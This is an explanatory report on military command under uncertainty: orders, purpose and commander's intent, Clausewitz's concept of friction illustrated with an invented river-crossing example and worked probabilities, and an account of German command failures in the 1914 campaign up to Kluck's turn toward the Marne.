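# Military plans, friction and commander's intent: how large hierarchies pursue a goal under uncertainty

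## What do plans, orders and intent tell a subordinate?

Armed forces are commanded through a hierarchy in which each officer receives a goal from the officer above, divides it, and assigns the parts to the officers below. One decision, such as to attack across a river, becomes separate jobs for thousands of people, most of whom never meet the person who made it. This works adequately while events match the plan, but in war they seldom do for long. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer and theorist of war, used the word "friction" for the accumulated difficulties that make real action fall short of what was planned. Armies have therefore had to decide what a superior should tell subordinates in advance, so that they can act usefully when the plan no longer fits and there is nobody to ask.

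In an invented example, a division wants to cross a river. Its commander tells one brigade to open a crossing, and the brigade commander orders a battalion to seize a road bridge by six in the morning. At ten past five, when the battalion is still two kilometres away, the enemy blows up the bridge.

### The chain of command and what it loses

An echelon is one level in a chain of command. Sizes differ between armies, but a company usually has more than a hundred soldiers, a battalion several companies, a brigade several battalions, and a division several brigades, or ten to twenty thousand people. Corps and armies are the levels above a division. The U.S. Marine Corps explains in *Warfighting* that senior commanders look weeks or months ahead and across a whole theatre of war, while junior commanders deal with the coming hours or minutes and the ground in front of them. The Marine Corps thinks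 commanders should try to impose less precision the further ahead they look.

News of the bridge has to pass up this chain of command. Suppose each headquarters needs fifteen minutes to understand a message and send it on. The leading company sees the explosion at 05:10. Its report reaches the battalion at 05:25, the brigade at 05:40 and the division at 05:55. If the division commander takes another fifteen minutes to decide, new orders reach the company at 06:55, an hour and three quarters after the explosion, when the enemy has probably done something else.

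The message also loses detail on the way. The soldiers on the bank can see that one span is down, that the piers still stand and that nobody is firing from the far side, but division hears only "bridge destroyed". The U.S. Marine Corps, in *Command and Control* (1996), gives several reasons for this loss in any chain of command. People at the scene sense more than they can put into words or have time to report. Everyone who relays a report interprets it a little differently. People who hear it second-hand also lack a sense of how reliable it is, which the Marine Corps considers especially dangerous when the information looks impressive on a screen.

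Faster equipment shortens the delay but leaves many of the other problems. The same manual opens with a story in which a battalion commander, watching his units as symbols on a touch screen, orders a platoon to turn up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach on the map. The lieutenant there faces thick, thorny undergrowth, and one of her squads has just found a better concealed route less than 200 yards ahead.

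Subordinates also lack information that their superiors have. The battalion commander at the river cannot see the rest of the division, so she does not know where the engineers have parked their floating bridges, whether another battalion has found a way over, or which stretch of bank the artillery is about to shell. The people who know most about the bridge may know little about why the division wanted it, unless somebody has told them.

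### The vocabulary

A plan is a worked-out way of getting from the present situation to a desired one. Planners usually consider several. The Forge's *JMAP Glossary*, a list of Australian military planning terms, calls each candidate a course of action, and the one the commander chooses becomes the concept of operations. A plan obliges nobody to act until a commander issues an order, which the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines as a spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. Most people in a division never see the division's plan, only the order for their own part of it.

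In an order, the task is the action to take and the purpose is the reason for taking it. The purpose often follows the words "in order to", as when the battalion is told to seize the bridge in order to let the division cross. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a mission as the task together with the purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps considers the purpose more important than the task, because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete while the purpose still holds.

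Purposes also connect the echelons, because a unit's purpose can be the task of the unit above it. The battalion's task is meant to secure a crossing, which is the brigade's task. The division wants to cross for its own purpose, such as cutting the enemy's line of retreat by road before dark. Commanders who assign a task should give it a purpose that serves the one they received from above. In the Marine Corps's view, a subordinate who gets a task without a clear purpose should ask for one.

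A constraint is something the subordinate must or must not do, which limits the choice of method. For example, the subordinate might have to keep off the radio until dawn, or stay east of the railway because another unit is operating beyond it. American manuals often call the prohibitions "restraints", but this report uses "constraint" for both. An end state is the set of conditions that a commander wants to exist when the operation is over. Here that might mean that the division is on the far bank with its guns and fuel, and the enemy's road is cut.

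Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result. Subordinates use it when the operation goes off course and they have to act without further orders. The U.S. Army asks for the intent to give a broader purpose than the "why" already attached to the task. The battalion commander would learn from her mission that the division needs to cross, and from the intent that it must do so in time to catch a retreating enemy.

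### One bridge, three orders

If the order gives only the task, "seize the bridge by 06:00", the battalion commander is free to choose her method, but once the bridge has been blown up she has no stated purpose to guide her choice. She can occupy the near end of the ruin, report that the bridge no longer exists, and wait. Or she can guess the purpose, but the same few words may lead to opposite guesses. In a sample order from the U.S. Marine Corps, the task is to control a bridge in order to stop the enemy escaping across the river. If that had been the brigade's reason, the explosion would have achieved most of what the brigade wanted, and she could offer her troops for use elsewhere. The brigade actually wants to get the division across, so the explosion is close to a disaster, but she cannot work that out from the task alone.

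Suppose the brigade commander also prescribes the method. The battalion is to advance by the eastern road with one company leading, halt at a wood at 05:30, wait through ten minutes of artillery fire on the far bank, and then rush the bridge. With this detail, other units know where the battalion will be at each moment, and the gunners can fire close to it without hitting it. But the battalion commander now has careful instructions for something she cannot do. If she needs approval to depart from them, and the question has to go to the division, she loses the hour and a quarter it takes to get an answer, and the gunners may meanwhile shell an empty bank on schedule. An energetic commander will act anyway, but the added detail doesn't help her decide what to do.

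Finally, suppose the order is to seize the bridge by 06:00 so that the division can cross the river. She now knows the bridge was a means of crossing, so she can look for another. She sends one company along the bank to find a ford and a second across in rubber boats to hold a landing place where engineers could bring in a floating bridge. Then she tells the brigade what she has done. The Marine Corps expects its subordinates to act this way, and to inform the commander rather than wait for permission.

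Even if she knows the purpose, she still cannot tell whether the engineers can reach the ford or whether a neighbour's guns cover it. She also cannot tell from "so that the division can cross" how late is too late. A good ford that needs a day's work would serve the purpose as worded. If she also knows that the division means to cut the enemy's road before dark, she will reject that ford and take a worse one that is ready now. This is the practical reason for a rule shared by the Marine Corps and the U.S. Army, that subordinates should understand the intent of the commander two levels up, who for this battalion is the division commander.

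### Detailed command and mission command

In detailed command, superiors prescribe how to do a task, and subordinates need approval to do it differently. In mission command, superiors state the task and its purpose and leave the method to the subordinate. *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a manual the U.S. Army has since replaced, called these the two basic concepts of command. The U.S. Marine Corps treats them as the theoretical extremes of a range and expects no commander to rely wholly on either. For some years the U.S. Army also used "mission command" for a staff function and for the system of people and equipment supporting it. It dropped those uses in 2019 because leaders had different ideas of what the term required of them.

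Detailed command and mission command deal with uncertainty differently. A commander who favours detailed command tries to reduce it by gathering more reports and processing them faster, then directs events from the fuller picture. A commander who favours mission command tries to manage with less information by letting people decide based on what they can see for themselves. The Marine Corps, which prefers mission command for the overall conduct of operations, objects that detailed command reacts slowly and works badly once something interrupts the flow of reports and orders. It also acknowledges that a decentralised system needs sound judgement at every level, whereas a centralised one needs, in theory, only one competent person at the top.

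Armed forces do not naturally move towards operating by intent. The Singapore Ministry of Defence, in *Balancing Between Operating by Instructions and Operating by Intent*, observes that militaries are precise and detail-minded, that they organise themselves around the task they expect, and that better communications tempt senior commanders to direct small units themselves.

The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) describes one operation near each end of the range. In Linebacker II, the American bombing campaign over North Vietnam in December 1972, Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 missions. Its staff sent the bombers to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, and had them leave by the same routes. It even prescribed the angle of the turn after releasing the bombs. Crews knew these instructions were contributing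 to the losses, but the headquarters would not take their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American wing based in Turkey received three broad tasks in northern Iraq, one of which was to deny the Iraqi air force a refuge there. The wing planned its own attacks and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day.

The Air Force chose these teaching examples to recommend mission command, so they prove little about which method wins more often. The circumstances also differed. The wing in Turkey had its own refuelling, jamming and fighter aircraft and a large area to itself, which probably made it easy to grant the wing freedom. Strategic Air Command had built its habits around nuclear weapons, for which the Air Force still wants crews to strictly follow detailed orders.

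A single operation can need both tight control and room for initiative. The U.S. Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter control, because many units must coordinate closely, while a pursuit leaves far more room for initiative. The brigade commander might let the battalion choose its own way to the river, and the division staff might then give every vehicle a place in the queue and a time to cross. The U.S. Marine Corps' general rule is that the senior prescribes the method only as far as coordination requires. How far that is depends on the operation, and officers can disagree about it in good faith.

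### Following the plan, reaching the goal, acting in concert

Three questions about the battalion are easy to confuse: whether it followed the plan, whether the division got across in time, and whether the units acted in concert, meaning that their movements and fire supported one another. Once the bridge is gone, the answers to these questions can differ.

| What happens after the explosion | Battalion follows the plan | Division crosses in time | Units act in concert |
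|---|---|---|---|
| The battalion arrives at the ruin by the set road and on time; artillery and neighbours keep to the timetable | Yes | No | Yes |
| The battalion takes a ford and reports it; gunners and engineers shift to match | No | Yes | Yes |
| The battalion takes a ford in a neighbour's area and tells nobody; friendly shells hit it and two columns jam one road, but the tanks get over before dark | No | Yes | No |
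| The battalion waits at the ruin, as ordered; a neighbour takes the ford without its help and at heavy cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| The whole brigade shifts to the ford together, and the riverbed turns out too soft for tanks | No | No | Yes |

A headquarters that checked only whether units followed orders would be satisfied with a battalion that arrived on time at a ruined bridge. If it checked only results, it might decorate the commander who led her troops into friendly shellfire, because the tanks did get across, and it would be no better prepared for the next river. The brigade at the soft ford failed because of bad luck or bad reconnaissance, even though its parts were working together about as well as anyone could ask.

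Coherence is the degree to which the parts of a hierarchy act as if pursuing one goal, whether or not they follow the original plan. The brigade at the soft ford is coherent in this sense. The units at the ruined bridge are coordinated with one another, but they lack coherence because an observer would not conclude from their actions that they were trying to cross a river.

For a single battalion, the example favours stating the purpose. But a division may have ten battalions, and an army many times that number. Each sees its own stretch of river, and may act sensibly on the same purpose yet get in its neighbour's way. Two of them might pick the same ford, for example. The U.S. Air Force, despite its enthusiasm for this approach, warns that giving subordinates more authority than the situation requires may lead to chaotic, uncoordinated operations. Detailed orders would have kept the two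 battalions apart, but only while the bridge was standing. Which way of specifying goals keeps a large hierarchy coherent?

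## Why does action in war fall short of the plan?

The explosion at the bridge ruined the battalion's plan at once, but most plans in war fail more gradually. In *On War*, left unfinished at his death in 1831, Clausewitz explains this with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his journey in the evening. The trip should be easy, since it is only four or five leagues on a main road with hired horses. But at the next station he finds no horses, or bad ones, and then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night. He is glad to arrive at all, even though the lodgings are miserable. Nobody was trying to stop him, and each mishap alone was hardly worth complaining about.

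### Why an army is not a machine

Clausewitz took the word "friction" from mechanics. In a machine, friction occurs at a few points, but in an army it occurs everywhere, because an army consists of individuals. Even the least important man in a battalion can delay it, although in theory the commander is responsible for carrying out the order and discipline holds the battalion together, so it should run with little friction.

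Clausewitz also compared action in war to walking in water, or "movement in a resistant medium", which is hard even when nothing has gone wrong. He thought this resistance was normal. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, stresses this because many readers take friction for a military version of Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will, and imagine that operations run smoothly until something interferes from outside.

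Clausewitz's idea of friction seems to have started with resistance inside his own army. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces his use of the word to a letter of September 1806, in which he complained that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. He wrote that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing his gifted teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Less than three weeks later, the French beat Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt.

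Clausewitz had expanded the idea by the time of *On War*. Book One has separate chapters on danger, physical exertion and information, all of which he counted as sources of friction. Exhaustion and the threat of death or mutilation make it harder to think clearly and act effectively. Poor information leads to wrong decisions and can sap a commander's resolve to decide anything. In an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, Clausewitz had listed eight main sources of friction, four of which concern information: insufficient knowledge of the enemy, rumours, uncertainty about one's own strength and position, and the tendency of one's own troops to exaggerate their difficulties. Modern commanders also lack reliable information about their own forces. Watts notes that by the fourth day of the 1991 ground offensive against Iraq, the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know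 where his leading forces were.

Soldiers now often speak of the "fog and friction" of war, but Clausewitz did not give the two equal weight. He mentioned fog several times, but *The fog-horn of war*, a commentary on the phrase, points out that he never wrote "fog of war". The closest he came was to say that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. Eugenia Kiesling argued for dropping the formula in *On War Without the Fog* (2001), and van der Hoeven (2024) follows her in treating friction, unlike fog, as an important theme in Clausewitz. In the chapter on friction, fog is weather that hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general.

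A general who could see everything would still have tired men, bad roads and a battalion that took eight hours to complete a three-hour march. The word "fog" is misleading because it suggests that a better view would solve the commander's problem.

### How small failures add up

A simple calculation shows why Clausewitz worried about small things. Suppose a river crossing needs 20 units in place on time, including engineers, artillery, infantry and the military police who direct the traffic. Each unit has a 0.95 probability of being on time, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are on time is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The plan therefore fails almost two times in three, although on average only one unit is late.

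To raise the chance of success to 90 per cent, the commander would need each unit to be late only about once in 190 attempts instead of once in 20. Alternatively, she could design a crossing that still works if any two units are late, which would succeed about 92 per cent of the time with the units she already has. The second option is probably much easier, provided that no late unit is the only one with a bridge.

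The calculation changes if the units tend to fail together. Suppose that heavy rain stops all 20 on 4 per cent of nights, and that each has about a 99 per cent chance of arriving on dry nights. Each unit still arrives on 95 per cent of nights overall. The table compares the two cases.

| The plan can survive | Success if failures are independent | Success if rain can stop everyone |
|---|---|---|
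| No late units | 36% | 78% |
| Two late units | 92% | 96% |
| Four late units | 99.7% | 96% |

When rain is a shared cause, the failures fall on the same few nights, so a plan that needs every unit succeeds much more often than it would if failures were independent. But spare units cannot raise the chance of success above 96 per cent, because on a wet night they are held up on the same muddy road. The chance that all 20 units are late is about one in 10^26 if failures are independent, and one in 25 with the rain. A commander who has looked only at each unit's record could not tell which of these situations he faces.

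Watts recounts that weather led to the cancellation of every sortie by the F-117, the American stealth attack aircraft, on the second day of the 1991 ground offensive. Units can also delay one another. If the engineers' trucks block the only road, the artillery behind them no longer has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time.

### Watts's general friction

Watts, a retired U.S. Air Force officer who flew over North Vietnam, asked whether friction was a passing or a permanent feature of war, in response to predictions that sensors and networks would abolish it. More recently, *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues that new technologies reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others. Watts uses "general friction" for everything that separates real war from war on paper. His first list keeps danger, exertion, uncertainty, chance and resistance within one's own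 forces, and adds physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy, and a poor fit between ends and means. He then reduces these eight to three causes that he thinks are built into war and that better engineering will not remove.

One reason is that human bodies and minds have limits. Douglas Southall Freeman, a historian of the American Civil War, observed that the men of one Confederate army could stand almost anything for four days but would usually crack on the fifth. Richard Swain, the historian of the U.S. Third Army, remembered this when he studied the 1991 offensive. After four days with little rest, commanders seemed to lose control. A corps failed to take a road junction that Schwarzkopf wanted, and it stopped at 1:30 a.m. although the offensive officially ran until 8:00. Watts suspects that evolution set this limit long ago. Two armies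 are weak evidence for a limit of exactly four days, and Watts acknowledges that troops who get enough sleep can keep going for longer. But it is hard to dispute that exhausted people make mistakes however good their equipment is.

Dispersed information is another structural cause. Watts borrows from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner could collect everything that buyers and sellers know, partly because they discover some of it only when they have to make a choice. Watts thinks the same applies in war, where information is spread across time as much as across distance. In February 1991, for example, the American-led coalition wanted to know whether it had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, to stop them threatening Kuwait again. Western observers were still arguing about it two years later. The answer came in October 1994, when Republican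 Guard tanks that had escaped in 1991 moved towards Kuwait. No sensor could have supplied it in 1991, because it depended on a decision that Iraq had not yet made. I find this Watts's strongest argument.

The last is nonlinearity. Beyerchen calls a system linear if small causes have small effects and one can solve a problem in pieces and add up the results. He argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before scientists had the term. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) gives an everyday example of a disproportionate effect. Garard's aircraft arrives late, changes gates and then needs maintenance. Each problem only delays the flight, but together they push the crew past its legal working hours, and the airline cancels the flight. Beyerchen adds that in war nobody can calculate beforehand which small delay will be critical.

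Watts also reports an experiment with a very simple mathematical model of battle, which James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation published in 1991. In each step of the battle, the Blue side loses one soldier for every 2,048 on the Red side, and Red loses one for every 512 on the Blue side. Each side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces cross a set threshold, and the reinforcements arrive 70 steps later. A side withdraws when its situation gets bad enough.

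In the model, having more troops does not always help Red. If Blue starts with 830 troops, it wins against up to 2,696 and loses against more. But if Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between, even though the model contains no randomness. Fixing the reinforcements in advance, instead of letting them depend on the state of the battle, generally eliminated the erratic results.

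Rigid orders can make a battle more predictable, but not necessarily more successful, since reinforcements on a fixed timetable will arrive whether or not anyone needs them. The researchers also warned against assuming that real battles behave like their model. The model shows that people who react sensibly to events can produce an unpredictable result even without bad luck, but not how often this happens.

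Together, the three causes make a good case that friction will persist. Watts overreaches when he adds that anyone who disagrees would have to overthrow the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. These concern heat and formal logic, and have little to do with delays in military operations.

### What Clausewitz recommends

Because friction is permanent, Clausewitz looked for people who could work in it, and his main remedy was experience. A general has to know friction to overcome it where possible, and to avoid expecting precision where friction makes it impossible. But a general should not be too impressed by it, and Clausewitz thought many experienced generals were over-anxious. Clausewitz wanted judgement so practised that it had become habit, like the tact of someone at ease in society, and he doubted that anybody could learn this from a book.

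Determination also helps, but Clausewitz warns that a powerful will crushes the army along with the obstacles. For ordinary soldiers, he relied more on habit and routine, which Garard calls the army's lubricant. Habit steadies the body during exertion and the mind in danger, and protects judgement against first impressions. Armies can instil some of it in peacetime through realistic exercises.

Clausewitz still valued plans. One of the eight sources of friction he listed in 1812 is the tendency to abandon a well-thought-out plan when the sights of the battlefield make a stronger impression than the reasoning behind it. He therefore wanted commanders to hold on to good plans for longer than they felt inclined to. *'Shadows of Uncertainty'* (2010), an article on chance in Clausewitz, quotes his advice that the commander should trust his judgement and stand like a rock against alarming reports,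 which come and go like waves. He thought dealings with an enemy were always unpredictable in detail, but a planner can still work out the enemy's likely replies and allow for them. Much of *On War* makes more sense as advice to planners than as a warning against planning.

It is hard to know when to keep to a plan. If the battalion commander sees the bridge collapse, she should change her plan at once. If a frightened messenger tells her that there are tanks on the far bank, Clausewitz would probably want her to carry on until she had better evidence. Many cases fall between these two, and for those he relies only on the judgement of an experienced officer. That may be right, but it does not much help an army whose officers are new.

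### Does friction explain too much?

If friction covers everything that separates real war from war on paper, anyone can blame it for any failure. Watts acknowledges the complaint that the concept is too broad to be a precise tool. He hopes that his three causes of friction will be more useful than the word alone.

Watts's own account of the 1991 Gulf War shows that the complaint is partly justified. The coalition had plenty of friction and still won easily, so he argues that what matters is the difference in friction between the two sides. But he infers partly from the lopsided result that Iraq had far more friction, then uses that friction to help explain the result, which is circular. His report that the Iraqis had no idea two whole corps had moved hundreds of miles west to attack them is better evidence, because it could have been established without knowing who won.

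Watts concedes that no single number captures friction, but researchers have measured one component of it in air combat. They reconstructed 112 engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one aircraft was destroyed. Of the crews shot down on both sides, 81 per cent either did not know they were under attack or found out too late to respond. The figure leaves out unaware crews who survived, so it does not measure how dangerous it was to be unaware.

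Later tests in flight simulators are better evidence, because they could have contradicted Watts by showing that better equipment decided the fights. In many of the more than 1,200 engagements, one side could fire radar-guided missiles from beyond visual range. Better equipment helped, but the most important factor was still how well the pilots understood what was going on around them. But each fight involved only a handful of aircraft, and nobody has comparable figures for a corps.

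Even real friction may not be an excuse. The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse* criticises the U.S. defence secretary for citing the "fog of war" to explain what he had not seen when American forces struck a vessel a second time, with wounded men probably visible in the water. It argues that the question is what leaders believed they were seeing, what they based that belief on, and whether they used disciplined judgement before ordering another missile. Clausewitz similarly held that critics of past campaigns should set aside what they have learned since and ask what they would have thought probable at the time.

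By that standard, some failures blamed on bad luck are due to bad planning. A commander cannot know which of her 20 units will be late, but if her crossing needs all 20 to be on time, she can work out beforehand that it will probably fail.

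## Why did the German plan of 1914 break down?

When the First World War began in August 1914, Germany planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn against Russia. By early September, the northernmost of its seven armies in the west had marched through Belgium, won most of their battles and reached the river Marne, east of Paris. On 9 September they began to retreat, and four years of trench warfare followed. German officers had trained before the war in Auftragstaktik, the practice from which mission command derives. In 1914 the army commanders knew roughly what their superior wanted, but they could hardly communicate with him or with one another.

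### What the armies had orders to do

The plan is usually named after Count Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff from 1891 until he retired at the start of 1906. France and Russia had become allies in the early 1890s, and Schlieffen doubted that a modern economy could pay for a long war. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) explains that he wanted to split one war on two fronts into two wars on one front each, and to win the first quickly.

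The best-known version of the plan is a memorandum from the winter of 1905–06. In the summary by Terence Zuber, a historian and former U.S. Army major, seven-eighths of the army would assemble between Metz and Aachen and sweep through Belgium and northern France. This right wing would pass west of Paris, keep turning the French left flank and finally push the French army into Switzerland. The other eighth would hold Lorraine, in the south. A French attack there would help the Germans, because it would leave fewer French troops in the north.

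Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, strengthened the left wing, which had 331,000 soldiers in 1914, according to HistoryNet. He also dropped the idea of marching through the Netherlands in addition to Belgium, so two armies had to squeeze past the Belgian fortress city of Liège before they could spread out.

The army commanders received their orders on 2 August, the first day of mobilisation, and Moltke called them to Berlin to discuss the plan. *Timeline*, a chronology of the German command in the campaign, reproduces the central passage of the orders. The bulk of the army would move through Belgium and Luxembourg into France, with the entire right wing swinging around a pivot at Metz and Thionville. The right wing would lead the movement, and the inner armies would keep in touch with the pivot. This statement of intention does not mention Paris or what the armies should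 do if the French slipped away.

The Germans numbered their armies from right to left. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outer edge of the wheel, with General Karl von Bülow's Second Army next to it. At the other end, the Sixth and Seventh Armies stood in Lorraine and Alsace. Moltke placed Kluck under Bülow for the opening moves, and he placed the Seventh Army under Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the Sixth. Moltke had no separate headquarters between himself and the seven armies.

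### Was there a Schlieffen plan?

After the war, retired officers argued that Schlieffen had left a plan for victory and that Moltke had spoiled it. Gerhard Ritter, the historian who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, thought the plan was inflexible and very risky. Both sides assumed that the memorandum was the basis of the war plan. Zuber denied this in 1999, and the debate has since taken up about 290 pages in academic journals.

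Zuber points out that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum for a war against France alone and left no troops to guard East Prussia, although German intelligence thought Russia could still send about 25 divisions there. The memorandum also called for 96 divisions, but Germany had 72 in 1906 and only 68 on the western front in 1914. In his last and largest war game, late in 1905, Schlieffen had the Germans wait for France and Russia to attack, then use the railways to strike back at each in turn, close to the German border. Zuber concludes that the memorandum was an argument for a bigger army and that Germany never had a "Schlieffen plan" for war.

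Several historians replied. Terence Holmes argued that he could account for the divisions in the memorandum, and later used it as a standard for criticising what Germany did in 1914. Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross defended the memorandum's place in actual war planning. Gross drew on newly found sources, and the volume he edited with Ehlert and Epkenhans has an appendix of deployment plans from 1893 to 1914. Annika Mombauer, a historian of the younger Moltke, credits Zuber with making people re-examine old assumptions. But according to *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, she thinks the dispute changes little about what we know of the war's origins.

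Most historians who have joined the debate reject Zuber's strongest claim. They treat the plan of 1914 as Moltke's modification of Schlieffen's ideas, and few would still defend the story of a finished, infallible plan. No one is likely to settle the details, because a British air raid in April 1945 burned the army archive at Potsdam and most of the original plans.

The missing divisions are good evidence that Germany could not have carried out the memorandum as written, but weaker evidence that nobody used its main idea, since planners often count on forces they hope to get. The memorandum was never the order given to the commanders of 1914, so judging whether they followed the plan means comparing their actions with the order of 2 August and Moltke's later directives.

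### Ahead of schedule in Belgium

The Germans attacked Liège on 4 August and held the city by the 7th, but the twelve forts around it held out. Heavy artillery, including 42-centimetre guns, smashed them one after another until the last two surrendered on 16 August. The First and Second Armies began their main advance on 18 August.

The fighting at Liège did not badly delay the Germans. According to *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, Schlieffen's timetable required Liège to fall on 16 August, and it fell that day. The First Army was then to march 15 kilometres a day to Brussels and 24 a day after that, reaching Abbeville, near the mouth of the Somme, on 1 September. By 27 August it was already around Péronne, further up the Somme. It had taken a shorter route than the one in Schlieffen's memorandum, but it was clearly not marching too slowly.

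The problem was that the enemy kept getting away. Between 22 and 24 August the German Second and Third Armies tried to trap the French Fifth Army near Namur, but it escaped. The German First Army beat the small British army at Mons on 23 and 24 August and part of it again at Le Cateau on the 26th, but the British escaped both times.

Bülow and Kluck were already quarrelling. On 21 August Bülow turned Kluck's First Army from west to south because he wanted it to guard his flank, but Kluck cared more about attacking the British. Kluck thought Bülow's authority over him had covered only the operations around Liège, so he telephoned Moltke's chief of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Gerhard Tappen, and learned over a very bad line that he was still Bülow's subordinate. He also knew little about the British. Moltke's headquarters had learned of their landing from articles in *The Times*, which placed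 them in the wrong area, and on 21 August it still believed that most of them had yet to arrive, although they were by then a day or two's march from Mons.

### Two aims in Lorraine

On the left wing, commanders disagreed about what Moltke wanted. On 6 August the Sixth Army's chief of staff, General Konrad Krafft von Dellmensingen, wrote down his understanding of the task, which was to delay the expected French offensive, shield the left flank, and counter-attack once all the troops were ready. Moltke endorsed the paper. This was in effect a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to a superior how he understands his task, and it should have prevented misunderstandings.

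The Sixth Army was supposed to be in charge of the Seventh Army as well as its own troops. But when the French took Mulhouse, in southern Alsace, the Seventh Army asked Moltke's headquarters for permission to retake it with two corps. Headquarters agreed, and neither consulted the Sixth Army. The Seventh Army won the battle, but one corps ended up more than 100 kilometres south of where the plan needed it, and both corps had used up their artillery ammunition.

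By mid-August Moltke wanted Rupprecht's Sixth Army to keep withdrawing, to draw the French deeper into Lorraine and trap them, but Rupprecht wanted to attack. On 17 August Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel von Dommes to explain the idea, without a written directive or a map. Rupprecht told him that the supreme command could either give him freedom or direct him step by step. Dommes came away believing that the Sixth Army would do its best to go on delaying, but it attacked on 20 August.

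The attack pushed the French back without destroying them, and on 22 August the Sixth Army reported an "overwhelming success". Moltke's staff believed the report and concluded that the French in Lorraine were fleeing. They could have moved troops to the right wing, but instead they ordered a pursuit and a breakthrough of the fortress line between Toul and Épinal. Three days later a French counter-attack stopped the pursuit.

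The Sixth Army kept receiving conflicting accounts of its aim. On 30 August a major from headquarters told it that capturing the fortifications around Nancy was necessary for final victory. On the 31st the army's own messenger returned from headquarters and reported that Nancy was not so urgent, and that the real aim was to keep French troops from moving elsewhere. Dellmensingen was baffled and went on preparing to attack Nancy. He then drove to Luxembourg himself, and Moltke persuaded him to wait a few days. Moltke seems to have been pursuing both aims at once, and each messenger had passed on whichever he had last heard.

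In the same week Moltke weakened the right wing directly. The German army in East Prussia had lost a battle on 20 August, and its commander was ready to retreat behind the Vistula. On 25 August, when the campaign in France looked nearly won, the supreme command ordered one corps from the Second Army and one from the Third to leave for the east. Both were still on trains when the Germans in East Prussia destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, so they missed that battle as well as the one on the Marne.

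### One transmitter, tired horses

Moltke moved his headquarters from Berlin to Koblenz, on the Rhine, on 17 August and to a cramped school building in Luxembourg on 30 August. Both locations were compromises between being near the western front and staying in touch with the east. When the First Army was around Péronne, it was about 330 kilometres from Koblenz in a straight line. In early September, the First Army's headquarters was still more than 200 kilometres from Luxembourg.

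*The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an essay on German command in 1914, describes how headquarters communicated with its distant armies. Headquarters had a single Morse transmitter for all seven western armies, with a range of 300 kilometres in ideal weather. Messages to the right wing therefore went through relay stations. French signals from the Eiffel Tower often drowned them out, and the operators had to send them again. Delays of up to 24 hours were frequent. As late as 3 September, the wires from headquarters reached only as far as the Luxembourg border.

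Communication was no better at lower levels. According to 1914-1918-online's *Technical Development*, every German army headquarters and cavalry division had wireless, but the sets were heavy and their range changed with the weather. *Communications Telephone* adds that headquarters had different equipment that was not always compatible. At first, the corps had no electrical link to their own army headquarters. Kluck's army set up these links after Mons, and Bülow's only after the battle of St Quentin at the end of August.

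Few people had noticed the problem in peacetime, because during manoeuvres the army could always borrow the civilian telephone network. Before the war, Moltke had also said that commanding generals only needed to be "informed about the intentions of the High Command", and that an officer could do this orally. He relied on men who had taken part in the same war games to carry out his ideas with little further guidance.

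The troops were wearing out too. Herwig's *Marne 1914* (2016) describes soldiers marching through stifling dust in heat of around 30 degrees. Tens of thousands dropped out with exhaustion, heatstroke, blisters, hunger or typhus, and others fell ill from eating unripe fruit. By September the right wing was fighting around 100 kilometres beyond the nearest working railhead, so horses had to haul food and shells the rest of the way. Few units counted the horses they lost, but one infantry division reported losing about 30 per cent, mostly to exhaustion and disease.

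The British and French were also tired. British infantry marched 200 miles or more in thirteen days during the retreat from Mons, with about four hours' rest a day, according to *Military Operations*, the British official history (Edmonds, 1933). But the British and French were falling back towards their depots and railways, while the Germans moved further from theirs each day.

### Kluck turns

On 27 August Moltke issued a directive to all his western armies, and most headquarters received it early the next morning. The First Army was to head for the lower Seine, west of Paris, and protect the right flank of the whole advance.

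Kluck did not follow it for long. The French Fifth Army had attacked Bülow in the battle of St Quentin and lost, and Kluck saw a chance to strike its flank as it retreated. On 31 August he turned his army south-east and crossed the river Oise, on a course that would take him east of Paris. He was still formally under Bülow's command, but Moltke released him the next day after repeated requests from Kluck.

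A new message from Moltke arrived on the night of 2 September. He now intended to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. The First Army was to follow "in echelon behind the Second Army", meaning staggered to its rear and to one side, and protect the flank. Von Kluck took this to mean that the supreme command had approved his turn, according to *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (von Kluck, 1920), an extract from his memoirs. He was probably right. His turn had already made the march around Paris impossible by the time Moltke abandoned it.

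But Kluck was about a day's march ahead of Bülow, and would have had to stop and let the French get away in order to fall in behind him. Instead, he left the IV Reserve Corps and a cavalry division to watch Paris and sent the rest of his army towards the Marne. On the morning of 4 September he told Moltke that he could not carry out the order to follow in echelon, and that only an advance by the First Army could force the enemy south-east.

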